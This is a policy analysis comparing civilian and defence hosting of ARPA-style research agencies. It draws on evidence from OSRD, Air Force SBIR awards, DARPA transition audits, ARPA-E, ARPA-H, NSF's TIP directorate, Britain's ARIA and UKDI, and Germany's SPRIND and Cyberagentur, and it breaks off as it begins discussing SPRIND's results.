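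Patenting in the favoured places surged during the war and fell back to its earlier level after it. It then began a sustained rise, according to NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs*, a summary of the 2020 version. High-tech employment and new businesses also increased. Gross and Sampat found that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s, and that American invention overall shifted permanently towards the technologies OSRD had funded. Their explanation is that research attracts more research, because universities, government-funded centres and companies gather where the expertise already is.

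The gains were concentrated in counties that had already patented heavily in the same technologies before the war. OSRD chose strong institutions, which would probably have grown anyway, though perhaps not so fast. The dip after the war makes it harder to attribute the results to an existing trend. Some of the local growth may also have come at the expense of other places, because engineers who moved to Boston, for example, were no longer inventing elsewhere.

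Fieldhouse and Mertens use a sample that starts in 1948 and so omits the wartime budgets. They think wartime defence research may explain part of the fast productivity growth of the 1950s, but their method cannot attribute any of that growth to it. An estimate that included the war might be more favourable to defence research.

OSRD's record also shows that national security research under civilian management can have large and lasting civilian benefits. But no comparable military-run programme operated in the same places, so nobody can tell how much of the effect was due to civilian management. The Army might have had much the same effect by spending as much money in places with good scientists.

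### Comparing funders by their patents

Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues (2026) compare funders more directly in *Where Do Technology Shocks Come From?*. They sorted postwar American patents by who paid for the research and who owned the patent, then looked at what happened to the economy after unexpected increases in each kind.

Patents that the government had funded but did not own, such as a university's patent on a discovery made with an NIH grant, were only 2% of the total but explained about a fifth of the medium-term fluctuations in productivity and GDP. The effects were concentrated in science-based patents that NIH or NSF had supported, or that belonged to universities, research institutes and start-ups. An earlier version of the study, *The Public Origins of American Innovation* (2025), also found that NIH and NSF had the strongest links to later productivity growth. Fieldhouse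 and Mertens, describing that work, place the energy department and NASA next.

This is some evidence that civilian science agencies produce more spillovers, but NIH and NSF fund different research from the defence department. Many of the most original publicly funded inventions were in health and biotechnology, where patents are important and the market is very large. The defence department would not have obtained NIH's results by spending the same amount on radar. The study also does not show which funder gets the most from each dollar, because an agency could produce valuable patents but very few of them for the amount it spends.

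Government-owned patents had weak effects on average, but a few were very important. An agency's average patent may therefore be a poor guide to its total contribution. DARPA's defenders raise the same problem about counting successes.

### Narrow and open topics in the Air Force

The US Air Force unintentionally created a better test of research management when it ran two versions of the same programme side by side. In the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, which 11 federal agencies run, small firms compete for research awards. The Air Force traditionally published very specific topics, such as a durable, electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added "Open" competitions, in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need.

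*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) measured how winning each kind of award affected a firm. Two of its four authors had ties to the defence department. Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell was an unpaid government employee to carry out the research.

Winners are usually better firms than losers, so comparing them all would exaggerate the value of an award. The study instead used a regression discontinuity design, comparing firms that scored just above the Air Force's funding cutoff with firms that scored just below it. Three evaluators separately scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial prospects. The Air Force added up the scores and funded proposals from the top down until the money ran out. Firms close to the cutoff should be very similar, so any later difference between those on either side is probably due to the award.

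An evaluator would have had difficulty pushing a favourite firm above the cutoff for winning, because no evaluator controlled the total score and the evaluators often disagreed. For 81% of applicants, at least one score was on the "wrong" side, such as a loser's score that was higher than the lowest score among the winners.

The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award before. In simplified form, Howell and colleagues estimated:

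Outcome = β₁ × Award + β₂ × Award × Open + controls + error

The effect of a conventional award is β₁, and the effect of an Open award is β₁ + β₂. When the outcome was winning a later defence contract outside SBIR, β₁ was −8.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and β₂ was 20. An Open award therefore raised a firm's chance of such a contract by 11.4 points. The other results were similar:

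| Outcome by January 2023 | Effect of an Open award | Effect of a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside SBIR | +11.4 points | No significant effect |
| Venture capital investment | About +12 points | No significant effect |
| At least one new patent | +8.9 points | Slightly negative |
| Further SBIR awards | No effect | More likely |

The differences are striking because the Open awards were smaller, paying about $50,000 for three months' work, while conventional awards paid $150,000 for nine months. Conventional awards had no detectable positive effect on contracts, investment or patents in earlier years either, so the differences did not arise simply because the Open programme took the best projects. A conventional award mainly improved a firm's chance of winning another one, although that result was only weakly significant. Officials worry about "SBIR mills", firms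 that live on these awards and never produce anything the armed forces buy.

Anduril, a weapons company founded in 2017, got its first government contract through an Open award in 2019. By the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in contracts from the Air Force, the Navy and Special Operations Command. One such company could justify the cost of a great many $50,000 awards, although Anduril had venture capital and might well have won government contracts without the Open award.

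### Better topics or better applicants?

Applicants to open topics were more likely than those to narrow topics to have venture capital already and to be based near San Francisco, Boston or New York. Perhaps the Air Force had just found better companies, and could have done as well by inviting them to apply for narrow topics.

Howell and colleagues found that adjusting for a firm's age, size and technology made little difference to their results. Among 507 firms that had applied for conventional topics and later applied for Open ones, an Open award still raised the chance of a defence contract by about 15 percentage points, though the effect on venture capital was no longer significant. They also used software to compare the proposals within each conventional topic and identify the topics that had drawn the most varied ideas. Winning an award in one of these less specific topics increased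 a firm's patenting more than winning one in a narrow topic.

The tests make it unlikely that the choice of applicants explains everything. The rest is probably because firms know about technologies that Air Force officials have never heard of, and officials who write a narrow topic can only ask for something they have already imagined. The Open programme also lets a firm adapt a product it is developing for civilian customers, and an interested military buyer then helps it attract investors.

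The result has limits. The awards were small, unclassified and only for small firms, and the estimates have wide margins of error. The later contracts are the best measure of military adoption in any of these studies, but the paper links them to the firm rather than to the technology in the original proposal. A contract also shows only that the military paid for something, and gives little idea of how useful it was. An open call may also fail to bring in a specific item the military needs, such as a replacement for silver paint on an aircraft.

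Unlike DARPA, the Open programme had no programme manager who set a technical target and steered several teams towards it. It is relevant to one part of the ARPA model, namely how tightly the funder specifies what it wants. The Air Force results support DARPA's rule against using a broad announcement to order specific hardware.

### The same programme in a civilian department

Howell had earlier studied SBIR awards at the energy department and found strong positive effects, including on patent citations. Compared with the Air Force's conventional programme, this looks like a clear win for a civilian host. But the Air Force got good results from Open topics without changing its host:

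| Programme | Host | Topics | Effect of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force conventional | Defence | Mostly narrow | No gain in contracts, venture capital or patents |
| Air Force Open | Defence | Any technology | Gains in all three |
| Energy department SBIR | Civilian | Broad | Strong gains |

Howell and colleagues point out that the energy department's topics are much broader than the Air Force's conventional ones, and typically cover a whole area such as solar hardware and software. NSF makes all its SBIR awards through open topics. The use of broad or open topics therefore explains at least part of the apparent advantage of civilian agencies, and a defence department can adopt it too. In 2022 Congress required every part of the Pentagon with an SBIR programme to offer at least one open topic a year.

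The host department may still have some effect of its own. In 2019 about half of the energy department's SBIR winners had not won an award in the previous three years, compared with a quarter at the defence department. The Pentagon offers so many similar research contracts that a small firm can make a living from them without selling a product. But its purchasing power also makes a $50,000 Open award attractive, because a firm that proves its technology useful may later win contracts worth millions.

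## Agency records: DARPA and its copies in other US departments

Economists compared two methods within one department when they studied the Air Force's two kinds of small-business award. Congress has made it possible to compare roughly the same method across departments, by copying DARPA's into departments with different missions and buyers. The copies also differ from DARPA in size, age and subject, so this is far from a controlled experiment. Auditors, evaluators and a few researchers with access to internal data have checked how some of these agencies performed.

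### How often the armed forces adopt DARPA's results

The most favourable count comes from *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson, 2001), a study that DARPA paid for. It listed 124 programmes whose results had gone into military systems, including some major systems still in development. The Potomac Institute, the think tank that carried out the study, put the rate at about three products a year over DARPA's first forty years and about five a year in the 1990s.

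The team followed 18 programmes that DARPA had started in fiscal year 1991, choosing them without regard to outcome so that the study would include failures as well as successes. They tracked each one until the services adopted something from it, DARPA abandoned it, or the study ended while work continued. The Potomac Institute called the success rates it could calculate exceptionally high by industry's standards. The design was sensible, but the sample was small, and the team admitted that its overall judgement was partly subjective.

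Richardson also recorded who paid for the work after DARPA stopped, for products that the services adopted in the 1990s:

| Route out of DARPA | Share | Who paid next |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to a service's buyers | About 60% | The service's procurement organisation |
| Through a company | 30% | The company, then the service |
| Through a service laboratory | 10% | The laboratory's research budget, then the service |

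In about 70% of cases, a military organisation took over funding as soon as DARPA finished. That fits David Mowery's argument that DARPA benefits from having a customer, but the study counted only military adoption, so every route had to end with a military buyer. By the team's own ratings, the products that went through companies had the greatest impact on average. Those companies had all invested some of their own money, which suggests that they expected a market.

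In November 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on 150 DARPA programmes that had finished successfully between 2010 and 2014. It could not determine what share had transitioned to military users, because DARPA defined and recorded transition inconsistently. GAO had first raised concerns about DARPA's records in 1974, according to the Congressional Research Service.

GAO then picked ten programmes at random and looked for what the successful ones had in common. The most important factors were military or commercial demand for the technology and a link to a field in which DARPA had a long-standing interest. Both were usually visible when a programme began. Working closely with the organisation expected to adopt the result and meeting clearly defined technical goals also helped. Ten cases are too few to show how much each factor matters. Military demand and close collaboration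 are probably easier to find inside a defence department, but any well-run agency can stay in a field for years and set clear goals.

GAO found that DARPA gave transition a lower priority than inventing radically new technology. DARPA left the job to its programme managers, gave them little training in it and did not regularly check their plans during reviews. The managers' short terms, one of the most admired features of the ARPA model, make this worse. Richardson had already concluded that high turnover among managers made transition harder.

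GAO recommended regular checks of transition plans, more training and wider sharing of technical data from finished programmes. The Pentagon carried out none of the three. It replied that DARPA's director already discussed transition throughout a programme, and that tailored training suited managers with short terms. GAO and the Pentagon also disagreed about what counts as success. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) reported that one programme had gone into "follow-on development", but GAO classed it as a failure to transition because its funding had ended.

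### The gap after a programme ends

DARPA stops at proof of concept, so someone else has to pay for the prototypes and full systems that follow. More testing could reassure a hesitant military service, but DARPA has no money for the later stages. GAO found that leading companies, by contrast, fund a disruptive technology through demonstration to help it win a customer inside the firm. The Congressional Research Service adds that some DARPA technologies do not fall clearly within any one service's mission, so they have no obvious customer even inside the Pentagon.

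The defence budget cycle makes the gap longer. After a project first appears in a budget proposal, the money can take almost two years to arrive, according to GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026). Suppose a four-year DARPA programme holds its decisive test in its last month. If a service waits for the result before asking for money, it will have none for nearly two years, and by then the team may have broken up. To avoid the gap, the service would have to ask about halfway through the programme, before anyone knows whether the technology works. Defence officials want more freedom to start projects quickly, but the slow process also gives Congress the information it needs to supervise them.

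Since 2022 a fund called APFIT has covered part of this gap. It pays for the first production runs of technology that is ready for use but not yet in the regular budget. Small businesses and companies with no more than $500 million in defence contracts are eligible. One award helped a small company make more mine-detecting sensors for uncrewed boats and submarines. The fund does not help most DARPA projects, because they end long before anyone is ready to start production.

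Other defence programmes report much better figures than anyone has produced for DARPA:

| Defence programmes | Projects that moved on |
|---|---|
| 20 transition programmes, reviewed in 2013 | Over 70% on average |
| Rapid Innovation Program, completed projects reviewed in 2014 | 22 of 44 |
| Three prototyping programmes, 2023 | 42 of 50 |
| Two of the same programmes, 2024 | 11 of 14 |

The 2013 figure comes from GAO's review of programmes that mostly handle mature technology, and the 2014 figure from GAO's check on a single fund. In the largest of the prototyping programmes, the services typically pay at least half the cost of each project, so they are very likely to want the result. These figures therefore show how much easier transition becomes when the technology is nearly ready and the customer has committed money, and are not evidence that DARPA is bad at it.

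The customer is also less united than Mowery's argument implies. DARPA answers to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, whose office has no legal power to make the Army, Navy and Air Force budget for its priorities. In 2021 that office created a fund for experiments that would help the services fight together. Navy officials complained to GAO that it chose projects the Navy did not want. Army officials at first believed the money was extra, then learned that the Pentagon would cut their other research to pay for it. In 2025 the department proposed cancelling the fund. When GAO suggested stronger central control over research budgets, the services replied that this "would restrict autonomy to an unacceptable degree", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2026.

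The Pentagon has tried to improve its records. In 2022 it widened the definition of transition to include technology that goes to industry or to another government agency, and in 2024 it set up a group to track transitions across the department. That work was continuing in August 2025. The wider definition will probably raise the reported success rate even if the armed forces adopt no more technology than before.

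### Two forecasts about a civilian DARPA

People were proposing a civilian DARPA well before Congress created any of the copies. Bill Clinton suggested one in his 1992 presidential campaign. A Carnegie task force wanted to turn DARPA itself into a national agency for dual-use technology, and a National Academy of Sciences panel proposed a corporation partly independent of government. In a short RAND Corporation paper, *Why Not a Civil DARPA?*, Donohue, Buenneke and Walker (1992) argued against all three. George Donohue had run one of DARPA's offices until 1989.

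Their main objection was that the government buys defence technology but not most commercial technology. They also thought DARPA looked smaller than it was. Its staff of about 150 relied on technical and contracting experts across the Pentagon, and on military intelligence about what rivals were building. A civilian agency would have to provide all this itself, so it would be "much larger, more self-contained, and less efficient". Its managers would also know their markets less well than military officers knew theirs.

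The paper was almost as critical of DARPA. Conflict-of-interest laws had made it harder for the agency to recruit from industry, and Donohue and colleagues thought it had become slower to cancel failing programmes, such as the national aerospace plane. Some managers had formed tacit alliances with influential legislators, who then steered projects to favoured places, including airship work in Oregon and Maryland. If that is right, housing an agency in a defence department protects it less from politics than supporters claim. Donohue and colleagues suggested comparing any new agency with the simple alternative of putting $5 billion into venture funds for technology companies.

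Fifteen years later, when Congress was considering ARPA-E, Richard Van Atta asked in his testimony to a House subcommittee, *Energy Research and the "DARPA Model"* (2007), who would take the new agency's results to the next stage. He pointed out that DARPA had needed help with this even inside the Pentagon. After DARPA stopped paying for drones, it took more than a decade and special attention from senior officials to bring them into service.

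Van Atta expected four difficulties. ARPA-E would need strong support from both the energy secretary and the White House. It would face more complicated oversight in Congress than DARPA did. Its rivals would include the energy department's national laboratories, which were large and had powerful supporters in Congress, and DARPA had never faced rivals of that size. Established energy companies might not want to try new ideas. DARPA had got round IBM's dominance of computing by building a community of smaller firms and university researchers, but he was unsure that anyone could do the same in energy. He advised starting with a few urgent problems rather than trying to reproduce DARPA as it was after thirty years.

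### HSARPA in Homeland Security

When Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, it also created HSARPA to find technology for agencies such as the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and the customs service. On paper, HSARPA had most of what DARPA's admirers recommend, including a security mission and customers in its own department.

HSARPA also had the right people, since former DARPA programme managers filled many of its first posts. But the Department of Homeland Security's leaders never let it operate independently, William Bonvillian wrote in Issues in Science and Technology's *A New Model for Philanthropy?* (2022). HSARPA sat inside the department's science and technology directorate, where officials above it limited what it could do. It had no protector like the defence secretary who wanted DARPA's early directors to challenge the services. After a reorganisation in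 2018, the directorate stopped running HSARPA as a separate office.

Bonvillian's account is brief, and his enthusiasm for the DARPA model may incline him to blame the department rather than the model. The case still matters for the choice of host, because a security mission, nearby customers and experienced staff were not enough to make the copy work. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the elements of the ARPA model work only as a set. That would explain the result, because managers cannot use their discretion if officials above them keep overruling them.

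### IARPA in the intelligence community

IARPA grew out of a research office that the intelligence agencies set up in 1998, and took its present form in 2007. It belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies but does not run most of them. IARPA has no intelligence operations of its own, so it must persuade the CIA, the National Security Agency and others to adopt what it develops.

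IARPA is only a partial test of DARPA's method outside the Pentagon, because several of its customers, including the National Security Agency, are part of the defence department. Having many customers can help, since a tool that one agency rejects may suit another, but it also means that no single agency has to feel responsible for paying for the next stage.

IARPA ran one of its best-known programmes, a forecasting tournament, from 2011 to 2015. Several university teams competed to predict world events, such as whether a leader would fall or a treaty would be signed, and IARPA scored their forecasts against what happened. One team did so much better than the others that IARPA stopped funding its rivals after two years. The programme had the measurable target that the ARPA model needs, and a civilian university team could win without military equipment. But the result did not oblige any intelligence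 agency to change how its analysts worked.

Bonvillian counts IARPA among DARPA's successful copies. Outsiders have trouble checking this, because much of what the agencies do with IARPA's results is secret.

### ARPA-E in the energy department

Congress authorised ARPA-E in 2007 and first funded it in the 2009 economic stimulus. Unlike HSARPA, it got real independence, with a director who reports directly to the energy secretary.

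ARPA-E is also the only ARPA agency whose internal programme data researchers have analysed statistically, according to Azoulay and colleagues. Two of them, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, found that ARPA-E would have rejected about half of the projects it funded if it had relied on review scores alone. For each programme, they ranked the proposals by average review score and counted how many ARPA-E had funded. If it had funded 22, for example, they drew a line under the 22nd-highest score. A strict ranking would have rejected any funded proposal below that line.

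More than half of the 22 winners in one programme were below the line. A higher score made a proposal only slightly more likely to win. Some managers said they paid more attention to the reviewers' comments than to their scores, and they chose projects on which reviewers disagreed more. The analysis does not show that the managers chose better projects than the reviewers would have.

Goldstein and Venkatesh Narayanamurti compared ARPA-E's awards with similar awards from other parts of the energy department, which divide sharply into basic and applied research. ARPA-E's awards were more likely to lead to patents, at least as likely to lead to scientific papers, and more likely to produce both. This comparison is especially useful because both sets of awards came from the same department. DARPA also led the armed services in Piore and colleagues' MIT patent figures, though larger awards partly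 explain its lead. Together, the two comparisons suggest that the method matters and can work in a civilian department. Neither comparison measured whether anyone used the inventions.

In 2017 a committee of the National Academies, which included two of Azoulay's team, published the main outside assessment of ARPA-E. About half of the agency's projects had published in peer-reviewed journals, 13% had obtained patents, and a quarter of the teams or technologies had attracted further funding. The committee concluded that ARPA-E was making progress towards its goals but could not be expected to have transformed the energy system in so few years. A new battery that succeeds in the laboratory might still take decades to affect the country's emissions.

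The committee was less happy with the technology-to-market team that ARPA-E uses in place of a customer, and thought the agency should "reconceptualize" it. The team works with every group of researchers on a plan for getting its invention out of the laboratory. Its advisers can introduce inventors to investors and warn them about regulations, but they cannot place an order, as the Air Force eventually did for stealth aircraft. ARPA-E later began giving some of its most promising projects extra money to build at a larger scale, which moves it further into the stages of development that DARPA leaves to others.

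The forecasts of 1992 and 2007 were right about some of this:

| Forecast | What happened at ARPA-E |
|---|---|
| A civilian copy would have to be much larger and less efficient (Donohue and colleagues) | It had about 15 programme managers and a tenth of DARPA's budget |
| Congress's rules would deny it DARPA's early freedom (Donohue and colleagues) | Congress gave it special hiring and contracting powers |
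| Without a government buyer, it would struggle to get results used (both) | Largely right so far |
| It would need strong support from the White House (Van Atta) | It survived several years without it |

The prediction in the first row is the most clearly wrong. DARPA's managers each handle about $30 million a year and, on these figures, ARPA-E's handle about $20 million, so the civilian agency is nearly as lean. However, Donohue and colleagues were imagining an agency for commercial technology in general, and ARPA-E has the advantage of working in a single field.

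The political danger Van Atta described was real, but he was wrong about the outcome. The White House proposed closing ARPA-E in its budgets for 2018 to 2021, but Congress raised the agency's funding in each of those years. ARPA-E received $460 million for 2024, which the White House later asked to cut to $200 million for 2026. Defence agencies can also face political attacks. In 2003 Congress restricted DARPA's Total Information Awareness programme, which aimed to find terrorists by searching huge databases, because critics saw it as a threat to Americans' privacy. But Congress objected only to that programme, and nobody proposed closing DARPA.

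ARPA-E has not yet produced anything comparable to the internet or stealth, but it is about fifty years younger than DARPA.

### ARPA-H and the National Institutes of Health

The idea of bringing DARPA's methods to medical research goes back at least to the 1990s. In *Does NIH Need a DARPA?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997), Robert Cook-Deegan argued that peer review at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) favoured safe ideas. His main example was a machine for reading DNA automatically, which Leroy Hood's team at the California Institute of Technology sought money to develop in 1981. NIH and NSF both turned the team down. A private institute funded the work, which led to the instrument that came to dominate the market. In 1989 NIH held a competition for large-scale DNA sequencing, which took about two years from planning to final decisions. NIH chose a project that relied on decade-old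 technology and a great many graduate students.

One bad decision does not show that peer review usually fails, and Cook-Deegan did not want to abolish it. NIH was handling 45,000 applications a year, far too many for DARPA's method of close supervision by a small staff. He proposed that one or two NIH institutes hire a few talented managers, let them choose projects freely, and compare their results with those of peer review in similar fields after four or five years. This would have been a good test of the method because the host agency and the subject would have stayed the same.

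In 2021 President Biden proposed a much larger agency, ARPA-H, with a first budget of $6.5 billion, to be part of NIH. NIH's leaders said that this would let it draw on their scientists and avoid duplicating their work. Critics, including Representative Anna Eshoo, feared that the agency would adopt NIH's cautious habits, and wanted it to be separate within the health department. Both sides accepted the ARPA model but disagreed about where to house the agency.

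Congress provided $1 billion for ARPA-H in March 2022 and let the health secretary, Xavier Becerra, decide where to put it. He placed it in NIH but had its director report to him. The House voted that June for a separate agency, but a law passed in December confirmed Becerra's arrangement. The law also kept ARPA-H's offices off NIH's campuses and let the secretary exempt it from NIH's policies. ARPA-H is legally part of NIH, but in practice it has much of the independence that the critics wanted. Congress seems to have cared more about who the director reported to than about which organisation housed the agency, and HSARPA's history suggests that this was sensible.

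ARPA-H received $1.5 billion a year from 2023 to 2025. Its link to the health secretary left it exposed to changes of government, and the new administration dismissed its first director in February 2025. It is too new to judge by the treatments it produces.

A health agency may find it easier than an energy agency to get government help at the last stage. DARPA had funded early work on mRNA vaccines, and in 2020 the government promised to buy hundreds of millions of doses of COVID-19 vaccine from Pfizer and Moderna. A former Google executive, replying in Issues in Science and Technology to the same article as Bonvillian, suggested that other ARPAs could use such promises instead of defence procurement. The promise came from a different part of government than the research money, so a research agency does not need to share a department with its buyer. However, the government placed an order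 of that size only because of a pandemic, while the defence department places large orders every year.

### The NSF's technology directorate

In March 2022 NSF opened its first new directorate in more than thirty years, for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP). Congress wrote it into law that August and told it to work on national and geostrategic problems as well as on getting research into use. TIP is an attempt to add research with a practical mission to an agency built around scientific disciplines. It is not a copy of DARPA, because it began with programmes moved from elsewhere in NSF, many of them for small businesses.

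Supporters presented it as an addition. The 2022 law authorised $20 billion over five years for TIP and $61 billion for the rest of NSF, but an authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress later provided far less. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, an opinion column that is openly critical of TIP, worked out how NSF shared what it did receive:

| | TIP | Six older research directorates |
|---|---|---|
| Change from 2021 to 2026 | +144% | −17% |
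| Change from 2024 to 2026 | +46% (+$283 million) | −16% (−$860 million) |

The programmes that became TIP had $369 million in 2021, and TIP has $901 million in 2026. Congress gave NSF's research account exactly the same amount in 2026 as in 2024, almost $7.2 billion, but the social sciences lost 40% of their money between those years, biology 27%, geosciences 22% and engineering 17%. Congress had said that no directorate should fall more than 5% below its 2024 level.

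TIP's gain equals only about a third of what the older directorates lost. Most of the rest went to polar research, administration and agency-wide programmes, so the figures do not support the simple claim that TIP took the money. Starting from 2024 also exaggerates TIP's growth. Its budget was about $880 million in 2023, before Congress cut NSF's budget, with the largest cut falling on TIP, so by 2026 it was only about 2% above its earlier peak. Widder reports both facts, though his headline calls TIP a subtraction. The comparison with 2021 is better evidence that NSF's priorities have changed.

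TIP is also moving closer to DARPA's method. Its new X-Labs programme, which NSF has described as a $1.5 billion initiative, offers teams $10 million to $50 million a year, with payments tied to milestones. It uses "other transactions", as DARPA often does. In June 2026 *Science* reported that NSF was cutting hundreds of its core programmes by 20% to 30% or more, and that people inside the agency suspected the money was going to X-Labs. NSF has not explained the cuts.

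DARPA's growth never threatened NSF grants directly, because the two agencies have separate budgets. Within NSF, mission-led programmes and basic biology grants draw on the same account, so when the total does not grow, one can expand only if something else shrinks. A government that wants a science agency to take on security research could avoid this trade-off by giving the new work its own budget line, as Congress did for ARPA-E.

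## Country comparisons: Britain, Germany and Canada

Britain, Germany and Canada have recently set up agencies to turn research into useful technology faster, but put them in different parts of government. Britain put its agency under a civilian department. Germany created two, one civilian and one under its defence and interior ministries, and Canada placed its bureau in the defence department. None of these countries has armed forces that buy on the Pentagon's scale, so their agencies had to decide how much of the DARPA model makes sense without such a customer.

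### Britain's agency without a customer

Boris Johnson's Conservatives promised a British version of ARPA in 2019, and the March 2020 budget set aside £800 million for it. Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser, championed the agency. By February 2021 the government still had not explained what it was for. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee said it seemed to be "a brand in search of a product", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ministers must set out remit of ‘high risk’ research funder* (2021).

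The committee wanted the agency to have a clear client, most likely a government department. Dunton (2021), in *Cummings’s UK ARPA vision is ‘brand in search of a product’*, listed the health department, the business department (for clean energy) and the Ministry of Defence as candidates. The committee thought £800 million would fund two missions at most, and that ministers should choose them before appointing a director. It argued that any client would make the agency's remit and governance much easier to settle, and did not favour the defence ministry over the others.

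The UK government disagreed. In its March 2021 policy statement, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)*, it refused to tie ARIA to one field, industry or departmental "customer", and accepted that this departed from the DARPA model. *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill* (Waitzman, 2021), a briefing for the House of Lords, summarised the government's formal reply to the committee in April. The government wanted ARIA to have an "open mission" to benefit society and the economy, and hoped it would form links with several departments.

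The policy statement gives the hypothetical example of an engineer who comes to ARIA with an idea for a flying personal vehicle that might have commercial, military or home security uses. ARIA pays her £50,000 to write a three-month proposal, then hires her and gives her £20 million over five years. Each of her decisions needs only two approvals. When the programme ends, ARIA's staff help her look for companies that might want the technology. The example shows how fast the agency could move, but it also illustrates the committee's worry, because nobody has said they need a flying vehicle.

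Cummings, who had left government by then, told the Science and Technology Committee in March 2021 that ARIA's freedom mattered much more than its budget. He also described how the department that needed a result could be the wrong one to run the work. In 2020 the prime minister's office took the COVID-19 vaccine programme away from the health department, whose purchasing he called a "smoking ruin", and gave it to a separate taskforce. But the taskforce had a precise goal and a government desperate to buy the vaccine, whereas ARIA started without a customer.

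### ARIA's first years

ARIA, a British civilian agency, has more freedom than DARPA in some ways. It opened in January 2023, outside UK Research and Innovation, the umbrella body for Britain's research councils. The law that created it exempts it from procurement rules and from freedom of information requests, which DARPA has to answer. Ministers cannot abolish it for ten years. They can order it to stop work that threatens national security, but they do not choose its programmes. The government approved one business case for the whole agency, so ARIA does not need the Treasury's permission for each programme.

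The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025) records what ARIA's leaders told MPs that September. Ilan Gur, its first chief executive, had helped set up ARPA-E. ARIA had a budget of £1 billion over five years, compared with about $4 billion a year for DARPA. It had 16 programme directors, its name for programme managers, and had committed about £450 million.

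Little of that money had reached researchers. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, cited a report that ARIA had spent only £16.5 million on research in two years. Gur replied that he had expected this, because the programmes last three to five years and pay out gradually. The explanation is reasonable, but it left MPs with few results to judge. Gur's best evidence was about how ARIA works. One programme director had decided within six months that two projects were not what they had seemed, and had moved to close them. Seven foreign organisations had set up British subsidiaries to take part in programmes, and about seven start-ups had emerged from ARIA's work.

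ARIA relies on investors, companies and other funders to take over its programmes, as a customer does for DARPA. Matt Clifford, its chair, said that ARIA should count a programme as a failure if nobody else wants to take it over after three to five years. This test is demanding and resembles the one DARPA faces at transition. Some programmes look for users early. For example, the programme on making AI systems provably safe led to a project with the drug company AstraZeneca.

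Neither man mentioned a military customer. Gur described a two-person start-up that builds autonomous ocean vessels and had attracted investment since joining a programme on forecasting climate tipping points. A navy might well be interested in such vessels, and an agency inside a defence ministry would have had good reason to introduce them. ARIA usually communicates with other parts of government through the department that sponsors it, which makes such chance meetings less likely.

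Reliance on investors has caused a different problem, which is that science firms may leave Britain. In 2026 the House of Lords pressed ARIA on whether they would stay. Kathleen Fisher, who now runs the agency, answered that this was "not only Aria's responsibility", according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026). A firm that moves to the United States may still benefit the world, but Britain gets less of the growth and has less control over the technology, which matters more for security research than for most other kinds.

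ARIA now answers to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, the third department responsible for it since ministers drew up plans for the agency in 2021. Because ARIA is legally independent, these reorganisations should disrupt it less than they would a programme run inside a department.

### The Ministry of Defence's own arrangements

The defence ministry, which might have been ARIA's client, has reorganised its own innovation work. In July 2025 it created UK Defence Innovation (UKDI), with a protected budget of £400 million a year, as the defence secretary announced in the UK Parliament's *Defence Reform* (2025). UKDI's budget is about twice ARIA's annual average. techUK's *MOD launches UK Defence Innovation and StratCom renamed* (2025) lists four organisations that went into UKDI, including the Defence and Security Accelerator. UKDI belongs to the part of the ministry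 that handles armaments, so it is close to the people who buy equipment.

The UK government's *A new era for defence innovation* describes UKDI's job as finding and buying innovative commercial products quickly, so UKDI is not a British DARPA. The government said UKDI planned to spend more than £142 million in its first year on drones and counter-drone weapons, including about £30 million to protect Britain and its allies from drone incursions. These are urgent needs that existing companies can help to meet. The Strategic Defence Review, in a passage quoted by the Australian website EX2, recommended a second organisation for early-stage research and links with universities. The review therefore treated early research and buying commercial technology as different jobs, even within one ministry.

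*Same, Same but Different?*, published by the defence think tank RUSI, welcomed a single point of contact for companies. It questioned whether UKDI would be a central hub, since the ministry had called it an "umbrella" and had not made clear how it would relate to some of the older units.

DARPA combines independent programme managers with a military customer. Britain has separated them, with the programme managers in ARIA and the military customer in UKDI. If an ARIA programme produces something the armed forces could use, UKDI would be an obvious place to take it, but neither body has to arrange the transfer.

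### Germany's two agencies

Germany offers a closer comparison because it set up a civilian agency and a security agency a year apart. SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, dates from 2019 and is in Leipzig. The Cyberagentur, which funds cybersecurity research, followed in 2020 in nearby Halle. Both hold contests in which several teams work on the same problem and the agency drops the weaker ones at each stage. They also both use pre-commercial procurement, a European arrangement that lets a public body pay competing teams to develop something without specifying it in detail.

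| | SPRIND | Cyberagentur |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible ministry | Research | Defence and interior |
| Annual budget | About €220 million (2024) | €109 million, its largest so far |
| Where ideas come from | Applicants, and contests on themes it sets | Needs of the armed forces, police and intelligence services |
| Main aim | Successful new companies | Prototypes for the security services |
| Typical contest | Smaller and shorter | €20 million to €50 million, often over five years |
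| Rights to inventions | Mostly stay with the teams | Agency keeps a share and can veto use abroad |
| Special legal freedoms | Its own law, passed in 2023 | Wants a similar law |

Germany gave its civilian agency, SPRIND, more freedom than its security research agency, the Cyberagentur. Until the end of 2023, SPRIND could support a promising project over the long term only by setting up a state-owned subsidiary to work beside the inventor's own company. The SPRIND Freedom Act let it buy shares in companies and limited the research ministry's supervision. The Cyberagentur has no such law. In 2026 an expert commission that advises the German government on research recommended giving the Cyberagentur more freedom and letting it take projects closer to use. In *EFI report recommends*, the agency welcomed the recommendation and said it could lead to a Freedom Act of its own.

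### What SPRIND has achieved

SPRIND has published more about its results than most agencies of its age. The figures are in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Bundesagentur für Sprunginnovationen* (2026), in which the government answered questions from the opposition party AfD and attached a formal evaluation.

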